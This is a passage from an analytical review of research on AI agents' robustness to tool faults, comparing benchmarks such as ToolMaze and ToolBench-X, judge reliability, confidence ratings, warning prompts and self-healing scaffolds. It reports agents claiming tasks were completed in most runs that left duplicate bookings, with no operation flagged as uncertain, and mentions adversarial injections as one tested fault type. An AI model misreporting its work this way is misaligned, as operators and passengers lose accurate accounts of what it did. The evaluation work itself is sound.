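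A language model, GPT-4o, uses the record of each run to identify violations and rate their severity. This makes it practical to check thousands of long conversations, but the judge can only use what is in the record. If the first confirmation took effect but its reply was lost, the record would contain a timeout followed by one successful booking, while Li's ledger would contain both bookings.

In a fault test, the judge might also count the injected faults against the agent, because its instructions are to rate every error in the run, and they list timeouts, failed calls and rate limits as errors. The instructions also describe scores from 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula treats those scores as medium and gives them half the weight. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the judge has reliability problems, and they list human-validated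 measures as future work.

### Using stated confidence to decide what to check

Staff can't check every run, but they could check those in which the agent reports the least confidence in its result. Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, with the full conversation available to it.

They test these ratings for calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether the ratings are accurate on average, so about 80% of the runs rated 80 should be correct. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

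Discrimination matters more for choosing which runs to check. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 rebookings wrong and staff have time to check 20. Checking the 20 lowest-rated runs finds all the mistakes if every failed run is rated below every successful one, but only four on average if the ratings are unrelated to success. An agent that rates every run 80 is perfectly calibrated here, but its ratings don't help staff choose which runs to check.

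That agent would also do well on the Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues use as their overall measure of predictability. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, in this case

$$1 - (0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2) = 0.84.$$

In tests on τ-bench, most models' ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, which is more open-ended, most models had some ability to tell the two apart. A fixed threshold is also risky when calibration is poor. If runs rated 90 are correct only 55% of the time, a rule that accepts everything above 85 accepts many incorrect runs.

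Faults may make the ratings harder to use. The prompt asks the agent to consider whether it met any errors, so an explicit fault may lower its rating even after a full recovery, while a silent fault gives it no such reason for doubt. Lost replies and repeated deliveries can also leave an agent confident in a bad result. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs that contained a duplicate action, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain. An airline could find such duplicates more reliably by searching its booking records for passengers with two seats.

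## What the fault experiments found

In published experiments, tool faults reduce the number of runs an agent completes successfully by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 90%. Much of this variation comes from the kind of fault the testers injected and the share of runs it affected. The same model can keep nearly all its successes when a service returns an error but lose most of them when the service returns wrong data.

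### Explicit and silent faults

Zhu and colleagues published the most detailed comparison, ToolMaze, in June 2026. Its 400 tasks use 270 simulated tools, including flight bookings, stock prices and smart-home controls. Nine models attempted every task with working tools and again under each of four kinds of fault. In most tasks a single tool failed, though the longest tasks could have one fault in each branch. Every model received the same faulty responses. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of six of the models with a standard prompt that did not mention tool failures.

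| Model | Working tools | Explicit transient | Explicit permanent | Silent transient | Silent permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 | 27 | 5.75 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75 | 60 | 32.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 59.75 | 30 | 6.75 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75 | 68 | 34.75 | 12 | 9.75 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 22.75 | 9.5 | 7.25 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42 | 42.25 | 18.75 | 3.25 | 2.25 |

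Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score with working tools, but it lost 28 points to errors that a retry would have cleared. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost less than 2 points to the same errors, GPT-5.5 fell from 70% to 67.25%, and Qwen3.5-397B did not fall. The scores of two smaller Qwen models barely changed, with Qwen3.6-27B going from 42.25% to 42.5% and Qwen3.5-35B from 41.5% to 40.5%. The scores are consistent with one run per task in each condition, in which case chance could hide a true change of about 7 points in either direction.

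The Qwen models completed far fewer tasks even without faults, so general ability doesn't explain why they held up when tools failed. They were more likely to retry. On tasks with only one route to the answer, Qwen3.5-397B recovered in 86% of the runs that hit an explicit transient fault, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered in 44%. In one published example, a failing model called the broken tool once and never retried it. A prompt that warned of tool failures raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's recovery rate on these tasks to 93%, which shows that it was able to retry.

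Under silent faults, every model in the table succeeded on between 2% and 12% of tasks. Zhu and colleagues tried to avoid false results that would be impossible to detect. They told the language model that wrote them to make each one "detectable by common sense or basic logic". Examples include a negative price, Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing, and a confirmed booking with no booking number. Success rates were almost the same whether or not a retry would have returned the right data. This may be because the agents mostly didn't notice the problem and so had no reason to retry.

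Agents may still have noticed faults in runs they failed. In Kraishan's experiment, agents treated the result as a problem in 58.8% of trials with a silent fault. To succeed in ToolMaze, an agent must also take the right next step. In another published example, a model recognised that the data was corrupt but called a later tool when it should have stopped, so the run failed. The standard prompt may also have discouraged doubt, since it told agents never to replace a tool result with their own knowledge.

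Agents still recovered less often from silent faults than from explicit ones when the prompt warned them to check whether tool results made sense. With that prompt, the nine models recovered on average in 81% of runs with an explicit transient fault and 28% of runs with a silent one. For permanent faults, the averages were 38% for explicit faults and 18% for silent ones.

### Tasks with more than one route

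ToolMaze also varies how many routes lead to the answer, with 100 tasks at each of four levels. At the lowest level, the agent has to call about five tools in a fixed chain. The second level adds a substitute for at least one step, such as a second weather service. At the third level, the agent has to replace one sequence of tools with another. Tasks at the highest level average 11 calls and contain at least two places where the agent can choose between routes. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rates in percent, again when it isn't warned about failures.

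| Task structure | Working tools | Explicit transient | Explicit permanent | Silent transient | Silent permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One route | 87 | 36 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Substitute for a step | 81 | 57 | 55 | 9 | 7 |
| Substitute sequence | 79 | 61 | 23 | 7 | 6 |
| Several choices | 61 | 42 | 24 | 7 | 8 |

Explicit permanent faults test most clearly whether an agent can use an alternative route, because the agent knows about the problem and can't fix it by retrying. Under these faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 6% of tasks with only one route and 55% of tasks with a substitute for a step. Part of that difference comes from the scoring rule, under which an agent with no route left must stop and report the problem to succeed.

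The drop from 55% to 23% doesn't have this problem, because both sets of tasks have more than one route and the model did about equally well on them with working tools. Switching to a different sequence of calls was much harder than replacing a single step. Between the same two levels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 68% to 38% and GLM-5.1 from 67% to 28%. Across the 300 tasks with more than one route, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 74% with working tools to 34% with explicit permanent faults, so the stopping rule can't account for most of the loss.

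An error can affect more steps in a longer task. Tian and colleagues see signs of this in ToolBench-X, where the best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 58% of tasks with up to three tools and 46% of tasks with five or more. But they don't give scores without faults for the two groups, and longer tasks are usually harder. In ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26 points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest ones even when every tool worked. Explicit transient faults lowered its score by 51 points on the shortest tasks and only 19 on the longest, so their effect did not grow with length.

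The structure of the system around an agent can also matter. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested three designs in which several agents divide a task, for example with one planning, another writing code and another reviewing it. Each agent depends on messages from the others much as it depends on tool results. A mistake by one agent can spread without any error message, because the agents communicate in ordinary language and a wrong statement looks like any other.

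The study injected 15 types of fault in three ways:

- **Changing prompts:** for example, telling an agent to accept everything another agent sends as true.
- **Rewriting outputs:** for example, swapping the coordinates in a tool call, or deleting the word "likely" so that a guess reads as a fact.
- **Redirecting messages:** for example, sending a message back to its author, or delivering the same one many times.

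Designs that let agents send work back for correction neutralised more than 40% of the faults that caused one-way workflows to collapse. In these designs, a later agent can catch an earlier mistake and have it fixed, a benefit similar to that of a spare route in ToolMaze.

But the 40% figure doesn't apply directly to tool faults, because several of the 15 types are defects in the agents' own instructions or in the user's request. One example is a request for a 10% discount on orders over $100, with the discount capped at $5, which no program can satisfy. The agent should ask the user what they meant, whereas an agent with a broken tool needs to retry or find another source.

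### Results by type of hazard

ToolBench-X divides faults more finely than ToolMaze, into five types of hazard. Tian and colleagues ran twelve models on all 1,106 tasks with one type of hazard in each task. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite solved the most tasks (51.3%), followed by GPT-5.4 (45.3%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (42.5%). GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen-3.0-30B and the reasoning version of Qwen-3.5-35B solved between 40% and 42%. The ordinary version of Qwen-3.5-35B solved 37.2% and GPT-4o 35.9%, while MiniMax-M2.7 and Kimi-K2.6 each solved less than a quarter.

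| Hazard | Average of twelve models | Best model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output drift (right value in an unexpected form) | 58% | 75% | 66% |
| Specification drift (tool no longer matches its documentation) | 42% | 52% | 45% |
| Execution failure (timeout or crash) | 33% | 46% | 33% |
| Cross-source conflict (incomplete or contradictory sources) | 32% | 46% | 31% |
| Invocation error (arguments lost or changed on the way to the tool) | 26% | 35% | 27% |

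These scores were all measured with faults, so they don't show how far the faults lowered performance. Only five models were also scored without faults, on a sample of 200 tasks, and their scores were roughly 35 to 50 points lower with faults. The sample kept the full benchmark's mix of tasks and hazards, so this range is probably a fair guide for those five models. It doesn't show the gap for other models or for any single hazard.

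Each hazard was tested on different tasks, so the table can't show which one lowers scores the most. Clean scores for each group of tasks would show how much of the difference comes from the hazard. Invocation errors are plausibly hard to handle, because an agent that made a suitable call has to work out that the arguments were changed before they reached the tool.

ToolMaze and ToolBench-X tested five of the same models. In both, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest average score across all faults, followed by GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although only 1.5 points separate the three in ToolBench-X. All five models did worse on ToolBench-X's execution failures than on ToolMaze's explicit transient faults. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, scored 36% on the execution failures and 68% on the transient faults. Part of the reason is that ToolBench-X limits retries and rounds, while ToolMaze allows 25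 steps. Some of the execution failures also require a different tool, so an agent that only retries will fail.

After the first failed call in ToolBench-X, agents most often tried the same tool again. They did this in 44% to 76% of runs, depending on the model, and ended fewer than 12% of runs immediately. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and GPT-4o both retried often, but the share of tasks GPT-4o solved was 15 percentage points lower. Retrying can clear a timeout, but it doesn't help when a field's unit has changed.

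Tian and colleagues also sorted the 8,130 failed runs by what the agent did. In 49% it kept making calls without recovering (unsuccessful persistence), and in 27% it stopped early or gave an invalid answer. In 13% it used the tools but combined the results wrongly, and in 11% it used too few of them. They drew the boundaries at the median number of calls, so the large share for unsuccessful persistence is partly due to the method. The shares still vary widely between models. Unsuccessful persistence accounts for 79% of the failures of Qwen-3.0-30B but only 28% of those of Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, which more often stopped too soon.

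### Two general claims about the gap

Gupta claims that single-run success rates overestimate reliability by 20 to 40%, and advises developers whose agent scores 90% on a benchmark to expect 70 to 80% in production. ReliabilityBench's own results show smaller drops. With 15 to 20% of tool calls failing, success fell by 7.5% for one agent design and by 10% for another. The experiments used 20 tasks, each run twice per condition, and two models that were already old by 2026, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

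No overestimate in the tables reaches 20%. The largest drop, from 96.88% to 84.0% with faults and reworded requests combined, corresponds to an overestimate of 15%. On travel tasks with working tools, agents passed 87.5% of single runs and passed both runs on 75% of tasks, so the single-run score is an overestimate of 17%. Those percentages are consistent with four tasks run twice each, with one failed run.

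The samples are also too small to rank the fault types reliably. Of the 80 runs for each type, 79 succeeded with only timeouts, 78 with partial responses, 77 with a mixture and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but they led to only two more failures than the mixture. The finding that agents usually succeed despite timeouts is better supported, because it agrees with several of the ToolMaze results.

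*HB-Eval* (Adam, 2026) makes a broader claim, reporting a gap in all 14 models it tested across 14,000 evaluations. The tasks ask for plans that respect stated limits, such as a delivery route that doesn't overload a vehicle. One-fifth of the trials had no fault, and the rest had one of five types: tool failure, corrupted context, random noise, an adversarial injection, or an adversarial injection combined with corrupted context. Adam gives no procedure for producing these faults. Two of the five types involve deliberate attacks, so the results don't isolate incidental faults.

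The evaluations form three experiments. One covers six open models and another covers five, with these scores:

| Domain | Six models: no fault | Six models: faults | Five models: no fault | Five models: faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98.5% | 78.3% | – | – |
| Cybersecurity | 93.4% | 52.1% | 99.0% | 86.7% |
| Robotics | 89.1% | 48.7% | 55.9% | 51.9% |
| Medical | 76.3% | 31.2% | 78.5% | 65.2% |
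| Logistics | 71.8% | 19.6% | 30.5% | 19.9% |
| Emergency response | 68.2% | 16.4% | 67.1% | 45.2% |

The average gap is 46.7 points for the six models and 12.5 for the five. Adam attributes part of the difference to mathematics, which only the six models attempted and has a very high clean score. But mathematics has the smallest gap of the six domains, so including it lowers the average gap. On medical tasks, the two groups had almost the same clean score, but their gaps were 45 and 13 points.

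The scoring rule is a more likely cause. For the six models, a run counted as a success only if the agent planned efficiently and recovered within about five steps. Runs without faults required no recovery, so the test was stricter when faults occurred. An agent that got the right answer after many attempts would fail, so the gap is larger than the drop in correct answers.

Adam also argues that the two experiments confirm each other, because the six models in one averaged 36.2% reliability and the five in the other averaged 35.6%. But the scores listed for the five models (73.0%, 70.9%, 61.4%, 44.2% and 32.1%) average 56.3%. The figure for the six is also doubtful, since their scores with faults in the table average 41.1%. The experiments supposedly have no models in common, but Llama-3.3-70B is in both, as the best of the six and the worst of the five. Counting it once leaves 13 models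 instead of 14.

The remaining experiment, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, is the only one with a separate gap for each model. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 10.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 22.5 points on cybersecurity, the only domain where it produced usable output. Its listed average of 4.5 points is 22.5 divided by five, which counts the gap in each of the four missing domains as zero.

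These results don't support a claim about every system. The clean scores for the open models combine several models, so an average gap of 12.5 points could include a model with no gap. Even the two models with full data each did slightly better with faults in one domain, GPT-4o in robotics and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in logistics. In the discussion of limitations, Adam restricts the universal claim to those two models.

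It is also unclear how many of their failures came from the faults. When Adam reran 100 failed cases for each model with a reminder of the task's limits, 85 of GPT-4o's and 92 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's passed. Many of the failed answers had left out required fields or broken a limit the model had acknowledged. That looks more like a failure to follow instructions than to recover from bad data, although a fault could have made the model less likely to follow them.

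### Why some agents score near the ceiling

Rabanser and colleagues found much less damage. Most of their 15 models scored close to the maximum for fault robustness, and Princeton University's tracker lists ratios from 0.81 to 1.00. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ToolMaze gives 0.64 for explicit transient faults, 0.35 for explicit permanent faults and less than 0.08 for both kinds of silent fault.

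One possible reason is that few faults reached the agents. The published pseudocode puts a fault in front of the agent in about 19% of ten-call runs, while the accompanying description implies 89%. In ToolMaze, the recovery rates imply that the fault reached Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 95% of runs. Suppose that a fault reaches a share $f$ of runs and that success in those runs is $r$ times the clean rate. If faults are equally common on easy and hard tasks, the overall ratio is

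$$R = 1 - f(1-r).$$

Using the ToolMaze scores for $r$ gives the ratios that two of its models would get at each level of exposure.

| Kind of fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 19% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 89% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit transient | 0.93 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Explicit permanent | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Silent transient | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
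| Silent permanent | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.23 |

At 19% exposure, every ratio falls within Princeton's range, even for faults that cause nearly every run they affect to fail. Low exposure alone could therefore explain why the two studies' results differ, if the pseudocode describes what happened. At 89%, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro with explicit transient faults comes near the ceiling. The calculation is approximate because the tasks differ and runs with high exposure often contain several faults.

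Low exposure to faults also helps explain Gupta's small losses. The test setup implies 120 runs with fault injection for each agent design. One design encountered 47 timeouts and similar errors, so at most 39% of its runs contained such an error. It recovered from 38 of the 47.

The mix of faults supports the same conclusion. At least 90% of the faults that Rabanser and colleagues injected were explicit, and almost all of them would clear on a retry. ToolMaze's closest equivalent is its explicit transient condition, in which five of the nine models kept at least 96% of the score they achieved without faults. GPT-5.5, for instance, kept 96% of its score there but succeeded in only about 19% of tasks on average under the other three kinds of fault. By contrast, Iannillo and colleagues used a mix in which 91.3% of faults were permanent, and task completion fell by 60%.

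The mix doesn't explain everything, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had ratios between 0.64 and 0.84 with explicit transient faults in ToolMaze. They would therefore fall short of the ceiling if such faults occurred in most runs. Their prompt included no hint that a tool might fail, and a different prompt or automatic retries could produce better scores.

Differences between the tasks probably matter too. ToolMaze puts its fault on a tool that the agent's route requires, while random faults also hit calls the agent doesn't need, such as a second lookup of the same booking. The answer to a GAIA question may also appear on several web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results at different ToolMaze levels show that a simple substitute can make a large difference. A tester would need to inject the same faults into both sets of tasks to measure how much of the disagreement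 comes from the tasks.

The cap on the ratio, by contrast, explains almost none of the disagreement. In ToolMaze's explicit transient condition, its only effect would be to lower the ratios of two Qwen models from 1.006 to 1. The cap can't make a large loss look small, though it can make scores near the ceiling look more alike.

The high scores from Rabanser and colleagues are therefore compatible with large losses in ToolMaze. They are evidence that agents, or the software around them, cope with occasional explicit errors that soon clear. They provide very little evidence about how agents handle plausible but false data, which the test did not include.

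ToolMaze and ToolBench-X tested models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol completed almost every task in Li's tests of lost and delayed replies, but more than a fifth of their runs failed when duplicate actions counted as failures. For these models too, the apparent effect of a fault depended on whether the test checked for damage that produced no error message.

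## Whether better models or scaffolds close the gap

In published experiments, models that score higher when tools work also complete more tasks when tools fail, but their scores don't drop any less. Retries and warnings reduce the drop, and in ToolMaze a warning helped some of the strongest models most.

### The objection that capability is enough

Rabanser and colleagues answer an objection to measuring reliability separately. It has three steps:

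1. An agent that completes every task is perfectly consistent, because it always succeeds. It can also be perfectly calibrated, by always reporting full confidence.
2. Models are becoming more accurate and will eventually come close to this point.
3. The success rate will then be a sufficient measure of reliability.

They accept the first step and compare it with fairness, where a classifier that makes no errors can't make more errors for one group than for another. But they consider it irrelevant in practice, because the best models still failed many realistic agent tasks when they wrote, and they expect developers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. As long as agents fail some tasks, two agents with the same score can differ in ways that matter to an operator, like the erratic agent C and the consistent agent D described earlier.

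For tool faults, this reply concedes too much. Suppose an agent completes every task when the tools work, so that $s(d,0) = 1$ for every task type. The fault term of the gap is then

$$\sum_{d,f} \pi(d,f)\,\big(1 - s(d,f)\big).$$

Even when an agent's clean score is perfect, this loss can be anything from zero to the share of runs that meet a fault. Rabanser and colleagues make the milder point that a model can score well on a benchmark and still degrade sharply under small changes. The strongest models in Li's tests completed nearly every task but often left duplicate actions behind.

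A stronger version of the objection is that an agent with the reasoning skills to complete hard tasks should also be able to recognise an impossible price or work around a broken tool. If so, losses from faults should shrink as models improve.

### Reliability over 24 months of releases

Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability across 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The index behind this finding is an average of three scores:

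$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{predictability}} + R_{\text{robustness}}\right).$$

Robustness is itself an average of three ratios, for tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests, so the fault ratio makes up one-ninth of the index. Raising it from 0.80 to 1.00 would add only 0.02 to the index. Most models also scored near the maximum on faults, which left little room for a trend. The wrapper may have cleared most faults before they reached the agents.

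The other parts of the index can change for reasons unrelated to faults. The consistency score falls if an agent calls its tools in a different order from run to run, even if every run succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that explores several routes may cope better with unexpected obstacles, so a habit that helps when a tool breaks can lower the index. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary by the same Princeton team, attributes this to large models having more solutions available to them.

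The predictability score partly depends on accuracy. It is based on the Brier score, so an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its success rate. Because the agents were severely overconfident on τ-bench, some of the improvement in predictability there may come from higher accuracy. The trend is evidence that agents have not become much more repeatable, but it doesn't show whether they handle faults better.

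### Model size in ToolMaze

Zhu and colleagues tested the link between capability and recovery more directly. For six open-weight models, they fitted straight lines to the success rate with working tools and to the recovery rate, using the logarithm of the number of parameters $N$:

$$\text{clean success} = a + 17.85\,\log_{10} N, \qquad \text{recovery rate} = b + 4.88\,\log_{10} N.$$

A tenfold increase in model size was associated with gains of 17.85 points in clean success and 4.88 points in recovery. The first gain is 3.66 times the second, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that fault tolerance improves that much more slowly than ordinary task completion.

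The ratio is less informative than its precision suggests, because the six models come from four developers and differences in training may explain much of both slopes. Qwen3.5-397B has eleven times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-35B, a model from the same family, but did almost no better on either measure. It scored 42% with working tools, compared with 41.5% for the smaller model. With the standard prompt, its average recovery rate was 29.6%, compared with 29.5%.

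The trends also can't continue far. At these rates, a model at 70% clean success would pass 100% after fewer than two tenfold increases. Raising the recovery rate from 30% to 90% would take about twelve. The slopes also measure different things, because a run can count as recovered and still fail later.

Size is an imperfect measure of a model's capability. In ToolBench-X, where every task contains a fault, Tian and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Qwen-3.5-35B had a success rate 4.7 percentage points higher than the ordinary version, although both have the same number of parameters. They didn't score either version with working tools, so reasoning may have helped with the tasks in general rather than with the faults.

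A comparison of all nine ToolMaze models avoids some of these problems. Averaged over the four kinds of fault, the three Qwen models lost about 25 points from clean scores of about 42%. The other six lost 37.5 to 55 points from clean scores of 56.5% to 77%. A weaker model has fewer points to lose, but the stronger models didn't consistently keep a larger share of their clean scores either. They kept between 28% and 45%, compared with about 40% for the Qwen models. The stronger models still completed more tasks under faults, between 19% and 31% compared with about 17%. An operator would benefit from switching to one of them, but its clean score would overstate its performance under these faults by more points than a Qwen model's would.

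### Warning the agent

In their second prompt, Zhu and colleagues warned agents about tool failures and told them when to stop. They also asked agents to check each result and mentioned that different combinations of tools might work. The table gives success rates in percent, with the fault columns averaged over the four kinds of fault.

| Model | Working tools, standard prompt | Faults, standard prompt | Faults, warning |
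|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 21.9 | 42.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 27.3 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 26.4 | 46.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0 | 31.2 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 31.1 | 40.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 19.0 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3 | 16.9 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.5 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's average rose from 21.94% to 42.00%. Its success rate reached 75.5% with explicit transient faults, almost the same as with working tools, and rose from about 6% to 25–28% with silent faults. The model evidently had skills it did not use under the standard prompt.

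This partly supports the objection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained about 20 points each, while MiniMax-M2.7 and the smallest Qwen3.5 model gained less than 3. A capable model can handle faults much better than a weak one, but in this test it often needed to be told that faults might occur.

The prompt also explained what to do, so the gain doesn't come only from greater alertness. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 51 points on single-route tasks with explicit permanent faults, where only stopping counts as success. This equals about 13 points across all 400 tasks, which accounts for its whole improvement under such faults. The warning brought it no overall gain on the tasks with another route available.

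### Whether a warned agent is still the same agent

A nominal score, measured without faults, applies to a model together with its instructions and scaffold, so adding a warning creates a new system that needs its own nominal score. Subtracting the warned agent's score under faults from the unwarned agent's nominal score would compare two different systems. The warning might make an agent repeat searches, run out of steps or refuse a task because it mistrusts correct data. Kraishan found that agents reported a problem in 26.8% of trials that contained no fault, so this risk is real.

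Zhu and colleagues list a second clean score beside each model's results with the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 76.25%, compared with 77% before, and the nine models' scores fell by half a percentage point on average. But they say they used the warning only in the tests with faults. If the second clean runs used the standard prompt, the experiment doesn't show how the warning affects scores when every tool works.

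Even a small drop in clean success could matter where faults are rare. Suppose the warning really did lower Claude Sonnet 4.6's clean success by 0.75 points and raise its success in runs with a fault by 20 points. It would help overall only if more than about 3.6% of runs contained a fault.

In their hint experiment, Tian and colleagues told the agent which fault had just occurred. An operator usually can't do that, but it can include a general warning in every request.

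### Targeted hints and extra computation

Tian and colleagues took the 200 ToolBench-X tasks that they also ran with working tools and let each of the five models retry the ones it had failed. In one condition, the agent got a hint describing the current problem in the tool environment. In the other, it got ten more rounds and a record of its failed attempt with any answers removed, but no hint.

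Hints raised success by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points and recovered roughly 60 to 80% of the loss, while extra rounds added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84.0% with hints and 52.0% with extra rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77.5% and 53.5%. Tian and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is diagnosis, because agents can often fix a problem once they know what it is.

Data from the full benchmark also suggest that making more tool calls is not enough. Across twelve models, the number of calls per available tool correlated only weakly with success ($r = 0.33$), and in a sample that small the correlation could be due to chance. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite solved the most tasks but made fewer calls per available tool than GPT-4o.

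The experiment probably overstates the benefit of better diagnosis in deployment. The researchers retried only failed tasks, so neither condition could lower a score, and they needed the correct answers to know which tasks had failed. A deployed agent that books the wrong flight after a silent fault isn't told that it failed.

The hints may also have included advice on recovery as well as naming the fault. The instructions for writing tool arguments mention hints that require particular fields or call for a value to be put into another form. If ToolBench-X's limit of one retry without a hint also applied during the extra rounds, the agents couldn't fully use their additional computation on faults that needed several retries. The large difference between the two conditions still supports the importance of diagnosis, but guidance and the retry limit may account for part of it.

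### What changes to the scaffold achieve

A scaffold can do part of the diagnosis automatically. The June 2026 study *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* describes software that monitors for signs of failure, infers the likely cause and selects a response to that cause. It retries or replaces a tool that times out, repairs badly formed arguments, refreshes old data and compares contradictory sources. It then verifies the result. Limits on time, cost and attempts stop it from retrying forever.

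The study compared this design with simpler ones on 100 simulated tasks. The table shows success rates in percent, and high fault rates are 40% and 50% at each eligible step.

| Method | All fault rates | High fault rates | One recovery attempt | Silent faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow, no recovery | 70.1 | 49.3 | – | 84.8 |
| Retry only | 94.5 | 86.7 | 85.3 | 85.4 |
| Start again with a new plan | 93.8 | 85.2 | 88.2 | 84.5 |
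| Self-healing | 98.8 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 100.0 |

Retrying alone produced 85% of the self-healing design's improvement over the fixed workflow. Matching the response to the fault helped most when few attempts were allowed. With five attempts instead of one, retrying succeeded 99.2% of the time and self-healing 100%. In a separate test, removing the component that identifies the cause of a fault lowered self-healing's success rate from 99.3% to 95.7%.

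Retries didn't help with silent faults, because these faults produced no error to trigger a retry. Only the version with a verifier caught every wrong result, while the same design without one succeeded in 82.4% of runs. The perfect score may be hard to reproduce. Each simulated task came with an expected answer and success criteria, and the silent faults broke those criteria by design. If the verifier could check results against them, catching errors was much easier than it would be when checking a new passenger's booking.

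These tests also used fixed rules in place of a language model, so they show what the recovery logic can do when nothing else goes wrong. In a small check with a live model, retrying, replanning and self-healing each succeeded in 30 out of 30 runs. In another check, turning off the verifier lowered the number of successful runs from 30 out of 30 to 29. The study therefore gives no evidence that self-healing beats plain retries for a real agent, though harder tasks might reveal a difference.

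The evidence from live models is better for narrower changes, such as the error guidance in *Same Error, Different Recovery* and the wrapper that Mansoor and colleagues tested. The guidance helped smaller models more than larger ones, the reverse of the general pattern in ToolMaze. This may be because specific guidance replaces reasoning that a small model can't do, while a general warning only prompts the model to do the reasoning itself.

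More elaborate scaffolds don't necessarily help. In ReliabilityBench, Gupta compared ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion, which also reflects on its failures and revises its approach. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). Reflexion also made more additional calls after a fault, an average of 1.8 compared with 1.2 for ReAct. Gupta suggests that reflection may amplify the effect of faults.

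The sample is too small to establish this. The difference in recovery is 13.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 31. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the faults as independent when they came from repeated runs of only 20 tasks. Even if the faults were independent, a tester would need about 160 faults per design to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. The evidence from the other comparisons is no stronger. When requests were not reworded, ReAct's success rate was 97.5% against 96.3%, a difference of one run in 80.

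### Dividing the gap between model and software

No fixed share of the gap can be assigned to the model or its software, because the effect of each depends on the other. Under faults in ToolMaze, switching from MiniMax-M2.7 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no warning added, raised average success by 7 points. Adding the warning to MiniMax-M2.7 raised it by 3. Making both changes raised it by 27, so most of the improvement came from the combination.

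Better scaffolds do more than better models to reduce losses from explicit transient faults. A scaffold can retry a failed search before the model sees the error, so a stronger model adds little. When an action changes data, the scaffold also has to prevent retries from duplicating it.

Handling explicit permanent faults requires both the scaffold and the model. The scaffold can switch to a substitute tool if a developer has listed one in advance. Otherwise the model has to find another route, and the ToolMaze warning helped much less with this than with retries. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 39.5% under these faults, compared with 75.5% under transient ones.

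Handling silent faults depends most on the model's judgement. Software can reject a negative price or a missing booking number only if somebody has written the check, whereas a model can detect contradictions that nobody anticipated. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success with silent transient faults rose from 7% to 43% when it was prompted to look for them. That was still far below its score of about 70% without faults, so a better model could make the largest difference here.

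Some failures can't be prevented by improving the model or the scaffold. No agent can detect an outdated arrival time that looks normal and that no other source contradicts, and Li's proof that checking alone can't guarantee exactly one booking applies to every model and scaffold. In these cases, the airline has to change the service or the data it supplies.

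## Estimating reliability for a particular deployment

An airline considering an agent needs to know how often the agent will handle its own passengers' requests correctly. The airline can estimate this by measuring the agent's success rate under each condition in its operational profile and weighting each rate by how often that condition occurs.

### The operational profile

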